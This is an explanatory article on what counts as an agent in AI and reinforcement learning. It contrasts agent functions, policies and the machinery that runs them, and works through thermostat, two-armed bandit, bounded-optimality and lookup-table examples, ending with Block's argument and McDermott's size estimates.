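# Defining an Agent as a Policy and the Machinery That Carries It Out

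## What do "agent", "policy" and "decision machinery" mean?

In artificial intelligence, an agent is anything that takes in information about its surroundings and acts on them. Chess programs and warehouse robots are agents in this sense, and many authors would include people and companies. Reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning where a system learns by trial and error from numerical scores, uses a narrower definition, in which the agent is whatever learns and makes the decisions. Its policy is the rule it uses at a given time to choose its next action based on the observations and scores it has received so far. Some formal definitions equate the agent with such a rule. Others also include the decision machinery, which is whatever produces the actions, from the program and its memory to the learning rule and the hardware. Researchers disagree about how much of this machinery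 to include in the definition, and about whether to include a body, a goal or a social position.

### One turn of the loop

A household thermostat is a common simple example of an agent. Poole and Mackworth (2023) count it as one in *1.3 Agents Situated in Environments*, a section of their AI textbook, because it senses the world and turns a heater on or off. Suppose a thermostat is set to 20 °C and checks the room temperature once a minute. Its maker has built in a margin to keep the heater from switching on and off all day. The thermostat turns the heater on below 19 °C, turns it off above 21 °C, and leaves it as it was between those temperatures.

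At 7:00 the sensor reads 18.5 °C, which is the observation. The rule gives the command "on", which is the action. The heater warms the room a little, the sensor reads 18.7 °C at 7:01, and the next turn begins. The environment is everything outside the thermostat that responds to its commands or affects its readings, including the heater, the air, the walls, the weather, and a child who opens a window. The agent-environment interface is the set of actions the agent can send and the set of observations it can receive. Here it is very narrow, since the thermostat receives one number and sends "on" or "off".

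Reinforcement learning adds another incoming signal, the reward, which is a number that measures how well things are going by a standard the designer chose. A designer who wants the room at 20 °C might set the reward to minus the number of degrees by which the room misses that target, which gives −1.3 at 7:01. An ordinary wall thermostat receives no reward and couldn't use one, because its rule never changes. A learning thermostat would use the rewards to revise its rule. For instance, it might learn to switch the heater off early, which keeps the room closer to the target because the radiator stays hot for ten minutes after the heater stops. Such a system is designed to maximize total reward over the long run, so it may accept a lower reward now for higher ones later.

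The hot radiator also shows why an observation differs from a state. The state of the environment is everything about the present situation that affects what happens next. A room at 20 °C will keep warming if the radiator is hot but will soon cool if the radiator is cold, and the thermostat's reading is the same in both cases. The history is the full sequence of observations, actions and (where the agent observes them) rewards up to a given moment.

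A policy is a rule that gives an action, or a probability for each action, for every state or history. A memoryless policy, such as "on below 20, off otherwise", depends only on the current state or observation. The action of the thermostat with the margin depends on its current reading and on whether it was already heating, since at 20 °C it keeps heating if it was and stays idle otherwise.

The standard mathematical model of the environment is the Markov decision process, or MDP. It specifies the possible states, the actions available in each, and the probabilities of the next state and next reward given each state and action. "Markov" refers to the assumption that once you know the present state and action, knowing what happened earlier doesn't improve the forecast. Harutyunyan, Dabney and Precup (2026) point out in *Cohering Reinforcement Learning* that an agent in such a world therefore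 needs no memory. If the agent receives only a partial view, like the thermostat's one reading, the model becomes a partially observable MDP, and memory becomes useful.

### Three things people call "the agent"

Someone who calls the thermostat an agent could mean one of three things. The first is the agent function, the complete mapping from histories to actions that the device realises, regardless of what is inside it. The second is the decision machinery that realises the mapping. The third is the whole thing, which includes the box on the wall, its sensor and wiring, and perhaps the boiler. (When the agent is a company, the whole thing includes staff and offices.) In daily life these occur together, so nobody has to choose between the meanings. The choice matters when somebody changes one of them and keeps the others.

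Older wall thermostats contain a strip of two metals that expand at different rates. As the room cools, the strip bends until it closes an electrical contact. A newer model measures the temperature with a chip and runs a few lines of code. If both turn the heater on below 19 °C and off above 21 °C, they have the same agent function but almost no machinery in common. An owner who watched only the room temperature and the heater could not tell which thermostat was installed.

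Turning the dial to 23 °C changes the device's function but not its machinery. The strip and contacts are the same, but the device responds differently to the same temperatures. However, which function the device has depends partly on where one draws the interface. If the dial's position counts as one of the observations, the function has not changed, because it already covered what to do at every setting.

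The whole can also change while the mechanism stays the same. In *True Believers*, the philosopher Daniel Dennett points out that a thermostat's control mechanism could regulate the water in a tank or the speed of a train if it were attached to different input and output devices. In each case, the mechanism would still close a contact when a signal fell below a threshold. Dennett uses the case to argue that a thermostat's link to the world is too thin to give its internal states much meaning, since the device has no concept of heat or of a boiler. The case also shows that "heating controller" describes an installation, because neither the circuit nor the mapping alone has anything to do with heat.

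In *2.1 Agents and Environments*, a later section of the same textbook, Poole and Mackworth build these distinctions into their definitions. They define an agent as having a body and a controller. The body's sensors turn stimuli into readings, the controller receives the readings and issues commands, and the body's actuators turn those commands into actions. They call a function from histories to commands a transduction, and a controller is an implementation of a transduction. They need both terms because no controller has access to its entire history, only to its current readings and what it has remembered.

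Their example is a program that buys a household's toilet paper. Under the mapping, it buys four dozen rolls if fewer than five dozen are in stock and the price is under 90 per cent of its 20-day average, one dozen if less than a dozen remain, and otherwise nothing. One controller stores twenty days of prices and works out the average. Another, which is easier to build, keeps a single running estimate and moves it slightly toward each new price. This estimate gives more weight to recent prices, so on some days the second controller will buy when the first would not. Saving memory in this way therefore changes the agent function.

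The body matters too, because it can act without the controller. Poole and Mackworth mention a robot's stop button and human reflexes. When a bystander presses the button, the robot halts even though its controller issued no command. Whether "the agent" stopped depends on which meaning the speaker has in mind.

### A standard model of the environment and none of the agent

In *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning*, Abel, Ho and Harutyunyan (2024) complain that the field has settled mathematical language for environments but not for agents. Anyone trained in reinforcement learning can name at least one canonical mathematical model of an environment, namely the MDP or a close relative such as the partially observable version. Abel, Ho and Harutyunyan find no clear answer when they ask for a canonical mathematical model of an agent.

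Abel and colleagues think it is a mistake to answer "what is an agent?" by naming a learning algorithm. It is a bit like answering "what is a vehicle?" with the name of an engine. Q-learning, a popular algorithm, estimates the long-run reward that each action will bring in each state and corrects the estimates with experience. It is one design that could sit inside an agent, whereas the MDP is a template for a broad family of decision problems.

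A better reply is that the policy itself, which does have an exact definition, is the model of the agent. But in its textbook form a policy describes how a system behaves at a given time, and learning changes it. The learning thermostat follows one rule in October and a better one in January, and its owner would still say she has one thermostat. Neither rule lasted through the winter, and neither rule made the revision. A mapping defined over whole histories can represent the learning too, and Abel has used agent functions of that kind to model the agent in other work.

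Abel and colleagues call the imbalance the environment spotlight. They find it understandable, because every MDP has at least one optimal policy that is deterministic and stays the same over time, and well-understood methods can compute it. Research has therefore focused on problems and their solutions, treating the agent as a means of producing a solution. As a result, they argue, researchers struggle to define even the difference between "model-based" agents, which use predictions of what their actions will do, and "model-free" agents, which don't. The field's basic mathematics mostly leaves out questions about bodies, limited resources and the agent's boundary.

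The habit is visible in software. *Gymnasium* (2024) presents a standard programming interface whose central abstraction is the environment. A researcher's program resets the environment and can then advance the simulation only by calling a "step" function with an action. Further abstractions cover batches of environments, the sets of valid observations and actions, and a registry of environments by name. The agent is whatever code calls the step function. Leaving the agent undefined makes sense in a library for sharing test problems, so this example of the habit does not show that anyone made an error.

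Abel and colleagues credit a line of agent models that goes back to Stuart Russell and Devika Subramanian in 1994, and they say that several recent proposals agree on many points. But researchers still have no agent model that they use by default, as they use the MDP.

Abel made the case in grander terms in a talk to a journal club in March 2026. According to the organiser's write-up, Hadi, in *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning (David Abel)*, he opened by arguing that some sciences advanced rapidly once somebody defined their central concept, as Newton did with force and Shannon with information. In Hadi's wording of the argument, "agency" today is where "computation" was before Turing, a word everybody uses without a precise definition. Abel also showed a slide with one candidate definition, a "bounded agent", which has a finite set of internal states, a rule for updating the state,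 and a policy that maps internal states to actions. The thermostat with the margin fits this description with two internal states, heating and idle.

The comparison with Turing may be too strong. His definition of computation won acceptance partly because rival definitions, including Alonzo Church's, turned out to pick out exactly the same functions. Definitions of agency still differ on whether a thermostat is an agent. Poole and Mackworth count it as one. Foster (2026), in *Agency as a New Organizing Abstraction for Computer Science*, seems to exclude it. Foster writes that "a process executes a program; an agent pursues a goal", and distinguishes agents from systems that merely execute a policy fixed before deployment, which is all a wall thermostat does.

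Hamidi and Deacon (2025), in *Illuminating the Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning under Evolutionary Light*, agree that the root problem is the lack of a theory of the agent. They add that the standard framework comes closest to such a theory in its account of goals as reward to maximise. They would start from the thermodynamics of how life began, which is very different from starting with finite internal states. These proposals may converge, as the definitions of computation did, but so far they look more like answers to different questions.

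### What depends on the choice

An engineer who defines the agent as a mapping can test it from outside by exposing the device to different temperatures and noting what it does. The metal strip and the chip then get the same result. If the engineer also counts the machinery as part of the agent, the test has to cover things like how much power it draws and how long its contacts last.

*Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar, Farquhar and colleagues, 2023) proposes a different test. It defines agents as systems that adapt their behaviour when the effects of their actions on the world change, and it sets out an experimental procedure for checking this. If we wire the thermostat's "on" command to an air conditioner, the thermostat alone fails the test because it keeps sending "on" while the room gets colder. A system made up of the same thermostat and a household that notices the cold and calls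 an electrician would pass.

Credit and blame shift in a similar way. If the heating bill falls, the saving may be due to a good rule, an accurate sensor or the person who set the dial. If the pipes freeze, a court would look to the manufacturer, the installer or the landlord, because a mapping can't be sued. *Validity Is What You Need* (2025) describes a basic sense of the word in which "anything that does anything is an agent", which includes a thermostat. It also points to legal settings such as fiduciary relations, in which an agent has obligations to the person it acts for, and a thermostat has no such obligations.

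An agent's goals are harder to locate. The rule "on below 19, off above 21" doesn't include a goal, and it would work equally well for keeping a family comfortable or growing orchids. Poole and Mackworth hold that a thermostat has preferences embedded in it, such as keeping the room pleasant, and that an agent's preferences are often those of its designer. But if the owner moves the thermostat to a greenhouse, its rule and circuit stay the same, and we can't explain its new purpose without mentioning the owner.

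## How is an agent written as a mapping to actions?

Researchers in reinforcement learning write a memoryless policy, such as the thermostat rule "on below 20 °C, off otherwise", as

π: S → Δ(A)

S is the set of states, A is the set of actions, and Δ(A) is the set of probability distributions over actions. The policy π takes a state and returns a probability for each action, such as 0.9 for "on" and 0.1 for "off". The thermostat rule involves no chance, so at 18.5 °C it gives "on" a probability of 1.

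This form suits an MDP. For the thermostat with a margin, it works only if the state includes whether the heater is already on. A more general rule can depend on the whole past.

### From states to histories

Abel, Precup and colleagues (2023), in *A Definition of Continual Reinforcement Learning*, take the more general course. Their interface has a set A of at least two actions and a set O of at least one observation. H is the set of all finite histories of action-observation pairs, including the empty one with which every interaction begins. An agent is then a function

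λ: H → Δ(A)

which gives a probability for each action after every possible past. The environment is a function too, e: H × A → Δ(O). It takes the history and the latest action and returns a probability for each possible next observation. Nothing else limits either function. The environment may change with the seasons or respond to something the agent did a thousand steps ago. A policy that looks only at the latest observation is the special case of λ that ignores the rest of the history.

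Russell and Subramanian's *Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents* calls these functions agent functions and distinguishes them from the programs that implement them. Abel and colleagues see "no real distinction between an agent and a policy", but Alexander, Du and colleagues (2023), in *Universal Agent Mixtures and the Geometry of Intelligence*, reserve "agent" for a function of the whole history and "policy" for a function of the latest observation.

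The third version comes from general reinforcement learning, a branch of theory that assumes as little as possible about the environment. At each turn, the environment sends a percept, which consists of an observation and a reward. Majeed (2021), in *Abstractions of General Reinforcement Learning*, defines the agent as a function from histories of percepts and actions to Δ(A), with the environment moving first. This function has the same form as λ, except that each observation comes with a numerical reward.

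### When the reward is an input

If the history includes rewards, an agent can act differently after two histories with the same actions and observations but different rewards. Abel and colleagues, however, assume that a fixed function calculates the reward from the action and the observation. They leave open whether the function is inside the agent or the reward arrives as part of the observation. Anyone who knows the function can calculate every past reward from the actions and observations, so listing the rewards separately adds no information. It does add information when the agent's designer doesn't know the function, or when the reward depends on something the agent can't observe.

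Majeed says that putting the reward inside the percept and computing it with a separate function give equivalent theories under mild assumptions. Such equivalences need proof, though. In *Representation and Invariance in Reinforcement Learning*, Alexander and Pedersen (2021) compared four frameworks that differed only in whether agents and environments could act randomly. With whole-number rewards, no two of the frameworks had conversions in both directions that preserved which of two agents does better. This result doesn't concern where the reward is placed, but it shows that a seemingly harmless choice in the definitions can matter.

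An agent may never observe a reward after its policy is deployed. *Model-Based Exploration in Monitored Markov Decision Processes* (Kazemipour, Parisi and colleagues, 2025) lists some reasons: the person who gives the rewards is away, a sensor fails, or the rewards existed only during training. The paper adds to the MDP a "monitor" that either passes on the true reward or sends the symbol ⊥, meaning that the agent observed none. When a supervisor goes home, the agent receives only ⊥, but its task stays the same because the supervisor would have given the same rewards if present.

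Reward therefore both defines the task and informs the agent, and it needs to be an input only for the second purpose. Kazemipour and colleagues illustrate this difference with a choice of three directions. One leads to a snake, another to gold, and the third to either a snake or a more valuable treasure, but the agent can never observe which. Their method assumes the worst about rewards the agent can never observe, so the agent takes the gold even if the third direction leads to the treasure.

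Other products continue to collect rewards while in use. *Position* (Behdin, Roice and Mesbahi, 2026) describes Cursor Tab, a code-completion tool that handles over 400 million requests a day. Every one and a half to two hours, the company updates the model's parameters using rewards collected from programmers' responses to its suggestions. In the paper's formula, the policy takes only a state as input, and the reward affects the policy through the updates. The reward is therefore an input to the service as a whole, which includes the updates, but not to the model between updates.

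### A bandit with two levers

A two-armed bandit is a slot machine with two levers. Suppose each pull pays 0 or 1, and the payout is both the reward and the only thing the player observes. The left lever pays 1 with probability 0.7 and the right lever with probability 0.4, but the player doesn't know this. The player pulls the left lever first, then repeats the same lever after a 1 and switches after a 0.

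A policy can follow this rule if its input is the history, but not if its input is only the latest payout, which doesn't identify the lever to repeat after a win. The table gives this policy's choices after zero, one and two pulls, with the probability of each history.

| History so far | Next pull | Probability of this history |
|---|---|---|
| none | left | 1 |
| left pays 1 | left | 0.7 |
| left pays 0 | right | 0.3 |
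| right pays 1 | right | 0 |
| right pays 0 | left | 0 |
| left pays 1, left pays 1 | left | 0.49 |
| left pays 1, left pays 0 | right | 0.21 |
| left pays 0, right pays 1 | right | 0.12 |
| left pays 0, right pays 0 | left | 0.18 |
| the other twelve two-pull histories | same rule, applied to the last pull | 0 |

The probabilities come from multiplying the agent's and the environment's probabilities in turn. If h₀ is the empty history, h₁ the history after one step, and so on, then

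P(h) = λ(a₀ | h₀) · e(o₁ | h₀, a₀) · λ(a₁ | h₁) · e(o₂ | h₁, a₁) · …

For the history "left pays 0, right pays 1", the product is 1 × 0.3 × 1 × 0.4 = 0.12. Alexander and colleagues prove that the product always separates into a factor that depends only on the agent and one that depends only on the environment. Here the agent's factor is 1 and the machine's is 0.12. The two functions together determine the probability of every history, and therefore the expected reward. This player's expected reward from two pulls is 1.31, compared with 1.4 for a player who always pulls left.

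Each step has two possible pulls and two possible payouts, so there are 4ᵗ histories after t steps, which is 16 after two steps and more than a million after ten. Because the player starts on the left and never chooses at random, only 2ᵗ of these histories can happen, or 1,024 after ten steps. The definition still requires the table to list a choice for each of the others. Those entries describe what the player would do if, for example, somebody bumped the wrong lever. Two tables that differ only in such entries count as different agents, although they would behave identically in every environment.

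Nobody needs to store this table, since a program that remembers the last pull and payout can produce the same choices.

Now suppose the player keeps an average payout for each lever and pulls the one with the higher average. After a few early tries, the player settles on the left lever and pulls it all through March. Then the owner changes the odds, the left average falls, and by May the player is mostly pulling the right lever. The averages can be calculated from the history, so a single table, fixed before the first pull, lists the choice for both the March history and the May history. As the player learns, the history changes and the player moves to a different row of the same table.

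Engineers now build systems that learn in this way. *Context Value Informed In-Context Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes a policy written π_θ(aₜ | sₜ, Cₜ), where sₜ is the current state, the context Cₜ is a list of all earlier states, actions and rewards, and θ stands for the model's parameters. The parameters stay fixed during use, and the policy adapts because the list grows. *In-Context Reinforcement Learning under Non-Stationarity* (2026), a survey of such systems, also allows the context to hold demonstrations, retrieved memories, summaries and written feedback.

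However, a function of the history can't use anything outside the history. Alexander and colleagues describe a program that checks the clock when it starts, then plays one way in the morning and another in the afternoon. No function in their framework corresponds to this program if the observations don't include a clock reading. A player who tosses a coin before the first pull, then always pulls left after heads and always right after tails, may seem to pose the same problem, because a function has no memory in which to keep the result of the toss.

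They show that a function can match this player anyway. It gives each lever a probability of ½ on the first pull. If the first pull was left, the coin must have come up heads, so the function gives "left" a probability of 1 from then on. When past actions don't reveal for certain which player was chosen, the function uses Bayes' rule to calculate each player's probability from those actions. Its expected reward in any environment is the weighted average of the players' expected rewards, or 0.55 per pull on this machine.

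### Base policies and a learning rule

If a learner is one unchanging table, its learning must be defined some other way. Abel and colleagues split the agent into a base set B, which can be any non-empty set of agents, and a learning rule σ: H → B, which selects one member of B after each history. The selected member then chooses the action. For a neural network, B could contain one policy for every possible setting of the weights, and σ could be gradient descent, the standard method of adjusting weights to reduce errors.

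For the player at the slot machine, B could contain just two policies, "always left" and "always right". The learning rule keeps the current policy after a win and switches to the other after a loss. This produces exactly the table above. Since both levers sometimes pay nothing, the player never settles on either policy, so Abel and colleagues would call the player a continual learner relative to B. If the right lever always paid, the player would switch to "always right" after the first loss on the left and keep that policy forever, so the learning would end.

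The base set could instead contain all sixteen rules that determine the next pull from the last pull and its payout. One of these rules is "repeat after a win, switch after a loss", so relative to this set, the player follows a single policy and never changes it. The player who counted as endlessly adapting now counts as fixed, even though the levers, the payouts and the table are the same as before.

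The dependence on B goes beyond this example. Abel and colleagues prove that for any agent in any environment, there are infinitely many base sets that don't contain the agent but can reproduce it by switching. Suppose a player always pulls left, and B contains two policies that alternate between the levers, one starting on the left and the other on the right. A learning rule that switches between these policies at every step can pull left every time. Relative to B, the player who always pulls left is therefore a continual learner.

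They acknowledge the difficulty and give two replies. First, they conjecture that any definition of continual learning will need some arbitrary reference point. Second, they argue that the choice is hardly arbitrary in practice, because an engineer has a particular network with a fixed number of weights and a specific way of updating them. The second reply seems right to me as a description of engineering, but it means that the base set comes from facts about how somebody built the system, and the table of choices doesn't contain those facts.

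With the base set fixed in this way, the definition helps predict which agent will do better. Abel and colleagues tested two versions of Q-learning in an environment that switched at random among ten hidden tasks, with a 0.001 chance of a switch at each step. One version kept correcting its estimates by the same fraction, and the other shrank its corrections towards zero. Over 250 runs, the version that never stopped learning earned more reward. The definition suggests this result because no single policy in the base set suits all ten tasks.

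*Rethinking the Foundations for Continual Reinforcement Learning* (Bowling and Elelimy, 2025) adds a third part. A state map S(h) first reduces the history to one of a finite number of states, which serve as the agent's summary of its past. A policy π then maps those states to actions, and a learning rule σ: H → Δ(Π) selects a policy, possibly at random, from a fixed set Π. Here "agent" refers to all three parts together, including the "policy" it currently follows. Freezing a trained policy means holding the learning rule's selection constant.

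Bowling and Elelimy use the split to change how researchers judge agents. Researchers usually train an agent, extract its final policy and measure how much reward that policy earns. Bowling and Elelimy object that a continual learner has no final policy, and that nobody can rerun the same situation in the real world. They propose a standard called hindsight rationality, which compares, at each step, what the agent could expect to earn from that point with what it could have expected if it had systematically replaced its selected policies, for example with "always left". An agent meets the standard if its average shortfall shrinks to zero in any environment.

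The player who switches after every loss fails this test because, in the long run, that player pulls left two-thirds of the time and earns 0.6 per pull, while "always left" would earn 0.7. "Always left" passes on this machine but would fail on one with the odds reversed. To pass everywhere, an agent has to respond to its experience. Bowling and Elelimy concede that this standard can't rank two agents, because each is judged on the situations its own actions led to.

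### Swapping the two sides

Agents and environments are both functions that take a history and return probabilities for the next symbol. Abel, Bowling and colleagues (2025), in *Plasticity as the Mirror of Empowerment*, point out that if you swap the set of actions with the set of observations, every environment becomes an agent and vice versa. A slot machine, for example, becomes an agent that observes which levers people pull and whose actions are the payouts.

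*Modeling Friends and Foes* (2018) reverses the roles of agent and environment by asking how we should play if we were the bandit, and uses the reversal to study environments that help or hinder a player. Majeed notes that an opponent in a game can serve as the environment for the main player. The two roles are less symmetric in general reinforcement learning, where percepts contain rewards and actions don't. After the swap, the slot machine is still a function from histories to probabilities, but it receives no reward. The reward marks one side as the agent, and somebody has to decide which side gets it.

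The history-based definition, then, excludes almost nothing from being an agent. It admits the slot machine, a player who always pulls left and a player who tosses a coin before every pull. *The Term 'Agent' Has Been Diluted Beyond Utility and Requires Redefinition* (2025) excludes simple input-output mappings such as basic chatbots. It requires a lasting effect on the environment, goals pursued through planning over several steps, and an awareness of state that persists between interactions. A system has an agent function whether it meets all of these conditions or none. The mapping can therefore describe how any of these systems behaves, but only the paper's stricter definition separates agents from other systems.

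Abel and colleagues speculate that the definition could be narrowed modestly by counting a system as an agent if and only if its plasticity and empowerment are both above zero. Plasticity is how much a system's observations influence its actions, and empowerment is how much its actions influence its later observations. This test would exclude the player who always pulls left and the one who tosses a coin before every pull, since neither responds to the payouts. But Abel and colleagues also prove that the agent's plasticity equals the environment's empowerment, and vice versa, so the slot machine passes the test whenever the player does.

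The test also gives an odd result for the player in the table. Abel and colleagues note that an environment with no chance in it forces every agent's plasticity to zero, because it could not have sent anything else. By the same symmetry, a player who leaves nothing to chance has zero empowerment, at least when the measure covers only that player and not a range of possible players. So the player who starts on the left fails the test, while one who tosses a coin to pick the first lever and then follows the same rule passes, though it's hard to believe that agency depends on the toss.

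The result also depends on what the observations are supposed to influence. In *Plasticity as the Mirror of Empowerment (David Abel)*, a write-up of a second talk by Abel, Hadi says that a fixed policy that responds to the current observation has some plasticity if you measure its actions, but none if you measure changes in the policy itself. In the same discussion, Abel acknowledged that the two measures leave out goals and internal models, and called them pieces of an account of agency.

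Defenders of such a general definition gain theorems that hold for every agent, whatever it consists of. Alexander and colleagues use one of these, the result about averaging players, to show that combining agents in this way can't compound their weaknesses. Abel and colleagues prove another, which limits the sum of an agent's plasticity and empowerment over the same stretch of time, so no agent can maximise both at once. The symmetry also lets the same mathematics cover an environment that contains other agents. In their example, Alice and Bob play poker, each one's actions are the other's observations, and Alice's power to influence Bob is the same quantity as Bob's susceptibility to Alice. A definition that ruled out environments as agents would need separate mathematics for Bob.

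## What does the machinery add to the mapping?

We can define an agent function that no machine could carry out. Perfect chess is a mapping from the game so far to the next move, but no computer can work out all of its moves within the time limit. Russell and Subramanian wrote *Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents* because they thought the standard theory of rational action required such functions. Their definitions start from the mapping and add the machine piece by piece.

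### From a program to an agent function

Time runs in separate instants, and at each one the agent receives a percept, which here means whatever comes in, with no separate reward. The agent function is

f: Oᵗ → A

where Oᵗ is the set of possible percept sequences up to time t and A is the set of actions. Unlike the history-based function λ, f involves no chance and doesn't take past actions as input. It doesn't need them, because anyone who knows f and the percepts can work out what the agent did. The function must give an action at every instant, even if the action is to do nothing.

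The architecture M is the fixed machine that runs the agent program and connects it to the environment. Each architecture comes with a set of programs it can run, L_M. At every instant, M takes the program l, its internal state i and the latest percept o, runs a limited number of instructions, and returns a new internal state and an action:

M(l, iₜ, oₜ) = (iₜ₊₁, aₜ)

For the thermostat with a margin, l is the switching rule and i is either "heating" or "idle". At 20 °C, M returns i unchanged, along with the command "on" if i is "heating" or "off" if i is "idle".

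If we feed every possible percept sequence to program l on machine M and note the action at each instant, we get an agent function, which Russell and Subramanian call Agent(l, M). Every program on every machine has one, but many agent functions have no program that produces them on M. Russell and Subramanian therefore define Feasible(M), the set of functions that at least one program in L_M produces on M. Their definition keeps M fixed, so it doesn't cover a machine that the environment can overheat or unplug.

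### The chess clock

A function is computable if some program eventually gives the right output for every input. Far fewer functions are feasible on the machine M, because feasibility requires a program that gives the right output at the right instant.

In tournament chess, a player whose time runs out loses, and a small flag on a mechanical clock drops to show it. Let f_opt be the function that would score the most points on average against human grandmasters under these rules. Since chess is finite, a program could search every line of play to the end and choose the best move against perfect replies, but Russell and Subramanian remark that this may take 10⁵⁰ times too long. The agent receives the dropping flag as a percept, but the program keeps searching. The agent therefore does nothing until long after the game is lost, so the function it implements is very different from f_opt.

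This problem doesn't show up in much of reinforcement learning because the simulator advances only when the researcher's program sends an action, as in the standard interface described earlier. A policy that takes a week to choose each move earns the same reward as one that chooses the same moves in a millisecond each.

Russell and Subramanian use the difference between the two sets of functions to separate two standards. Let V be the expected utility that an agent earns across a set of environments **E**, by a measure that the designer chooses. Perfect rationality means having the best of all functions, and bounded optimality means having the best program that the machine can run:

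f_opt = argmax V(f, **E**), over all agent functions f

l_opt = argmax V(l, M, **E**), over all programs l in L_M

A computer with 8 megabytes of memory can hold 2 to the power 2²⁶ different programs, and only a small share of them play legal chess. But the number is finite, so at least one program has the best expected score on that computer and meets the standard. The standard makes sense even if nobody knows which program that is.

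The statistician I. J. Good had earlier proposed choosing the best deliberation for each decision, taking into account the time it uses. But choosing how to deliberate also takes time, sometimes more than the decision itself. Russell and Subramanian avoid this problem by comparing whole programs. A program that sometimes deliberates for too long can still be the best one available, because any program that always chose the right amount of deliberation might be too slow.

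These definitions add only a limited amount to the mapping, because they define the value of a program on a machine as the value of the agent function it realises there. Two programs that realise the same function therefore have the same value, however different they are inside. A defender of the mapping could accept everything so far and still say that the machine limits which agents can exist but is not part of any agent.

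### Three rules and a deadline

Russell and Subramanian give a small example in which the best design depends on the machine. An agent has three rules for making the same decision. A rule's quality is the expected reward from following its recommendation. Rule r₁ has quality 0.2 and takes 2 seconds to run, r₂ has quality 0.5 and takes 5 seconds, and r₃ has quality 0.7 and takes 7 seconds.

A deadline arrives at a random time between 0 and 10 seconds, with every moment equally likely. A signal announces it, and the agent immediately follows the best rule it has finished running. If it has finished none, it earns nothing.

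Suppose the program runs all three rules in order. It finishes r₁ at 2 seconds and r₂ at 7 seconds, and it would finish r₃ at 14 seconds, which is too late to matter. With probability 0.5, the deadline falls between 2 and 7 seconds and the agent earns 0.2. With probability 0.3, it falls between 7 and 10 seconds and the agent earns 0.5. The expected reward is 0.5 × 0.2 + 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.25.

The table compares this program with some others, on the original machine and on one that runs every rule twice as fast.

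| Program | Original machine | Machine twice as fast |
|---|---|---|
| r₁ alone | 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.16 | 0.9 × 0.2 = 0.18 |
| r₂ alone | 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25 | 0.75 × 0.5 = 0.375 |
| r₃ alone | 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.21 | 0.65 × 0.7 = 0.455 |
| r₂, then r₃ | 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25 | 0.35 × 0.5 + 0.4 × 0.7 = 0.455 |
| r₁, r₂, then r₃ | 0.5 × 0.2 + 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.25 | 0.25 × 0.2 + 0.35 × 0.5 + 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.435 |

Rule r₃ makes the best recommendations, but on the original machine it earns 0.21, less than r₂ alone, which ties with the full sequence for the highest value any program can reach. On the faster machine, r₃ beats r₂. The recommendations are the same in both columns, so a designer can't tell which rule to install from a description of the agent that lists only what each rule recommends.

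The program's text isn't enough to predict what the agent will do either, because the same program can have different agent functions on different machines. Running r₂ and then r₃ is optimal on both machines, but if the deadline comes at 8 seconds, the slower machine follows r₂ and the faster one follows r₃.

On both machines, no sequence beats the best single rule. Russell and Subramanian did find an advantage for sequences when they simulated a mail sorter that reads postcodes with neural networks. The sorter rejects a letter if no network has finished reading it by the time the next one arrives. They compared the best single network with the best sequence drawn from forty networks of different speeds. Both did best at about six letters a minute, and at that rate the sequence was about 7 per cent better on the same hardware. Starting the sequence with a quick network reduced the number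 of rejected letters.

The optimal program can depend on the exact machine, which limits what the theory can tell us about agents in general. Russell and Subramanian therefore also define a looser standard, asymptotic bounded optimality, which a good general design can still meet when the hardware changes. Roughly, a program meets it if, on a machine faster by some constant factor, it would do at least as well as any rival does on the original machine, even in the hardest environments. For the three rules, they construct a program that tries r₁, then r₁ again, then r₃. On a machine four times as fast, its answer at every moment is at least as good as the one the optimal sequence r₁, r₂ has on the original. The program repeats r₁ because it follows a general recipe of doubling the time limit at each stage, which works without knowing when the deadline will fall.

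### A lookup table and a planner

One agent function can also have many programs. For example, a warehouse robot might receive one of ten possible readings at each step and make twenty moves. Its program could be a planner that stores a map and works out a route at each step, or a table that lists the planner's move for every possible sequence of readings.

After one reading there are 10 possible sequences, after two there are 100, and so on, so the table needs

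10 + 10² + 10³ + … + 10²⁰ ≈ 1.1 × 10²⁰ entries.

At one byte per entry, the table would take up about 111 million terabytes, and a computer that filled in a billion entries a second would need about 3,500 years to finish it. Allowing the robot a twenty-first move would make the table ten times as large, while the planner would only have to run once more.

Suppose somebody built the table anyway. If it always gave the same move at the same instant as the planner, the two robots would have the same agent function. They would still differ in how much storage and power they use, and in how much work it takes to change them. An engineer may need only one edit to the planner's code to send it to a different loading bay, but would have to recalculate a large part of the table to do the same. The agent function covers every change that reaches the robot as a reading, but not changes that somebody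 makes to its code or table.

A table of f_opt would be bounded optimal on a machine with enough memory, since no program can do better than the best function. By the standard of bounded optimality, then, the only thing wrong with a table is its size. Philosophers have debated whether anything else is wrong with tables.

### Block's argument

The debate grew out of the Turing Test, in which a judge exchanges typed messages with a person and a machine and tries to tell which is which. Some people took the test to show that intelligence is the capacity to reply sensibly to whatever anyone types. In *Psychologism and Behaviorism*, the philosopher Ned Block argues that this view is wrong. By intelligence he means having thought or reason at all, not being cleverer than another system.

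Suppose the test lasts an hour. People type at a limited speed, so only finitely many conversations fit into that time. Block imagines a large, clever team that writes a sensible reply for every point in every conversation, perhaps by working out what his Aunt Bertha would say. The team stores the replies in a tree. When the judge types a sentence, the machine follows the matching branch and prints the reply stored there.

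This machine has a sensible reply to anything the judge can type, but it only matches text. Block concludes that it "has the intelligence of a toaster", and that any intelligence it shows belongs to the team. If he is right, two systems can behave identically in every possible conversation even though only one is intelligent. His view, which he calls psychologism, is that whether behaviour is intelligent depends partly on the processing that produces it.

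Block rules out only one kind of processing. Martians who reasoned in an entirely different way from us could still be intelligent, and he would call it chauvinism to deny that. He compares the machine to Jones, who plays two chess grandmasters at once by copying each one's moves to the other board. Jones's moves are brilliant, but once we know the method, they are no evidence that Jones is brilliant.

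### How much the size of the table matters

An obvious objection is that nobody could build the machine. Block puts the number of conversations at around 10¹⁵⁰⁰. McDermott (2013), in *On The Claim That A Table-Lookup Program Could Pass The Turing Test*, estimates about 10¹⁷⁵⁰⁰ points in the tree for some fifty exchanges, even after limiting the judge mostly to common words. McDermott adds that the table must store how long to wait before each answer, because Aunt Bertha would take longer to divide 40,803 by 203 than to add 347 and 702, and a machine that answered both at the same speed would reveal that it was a machine.

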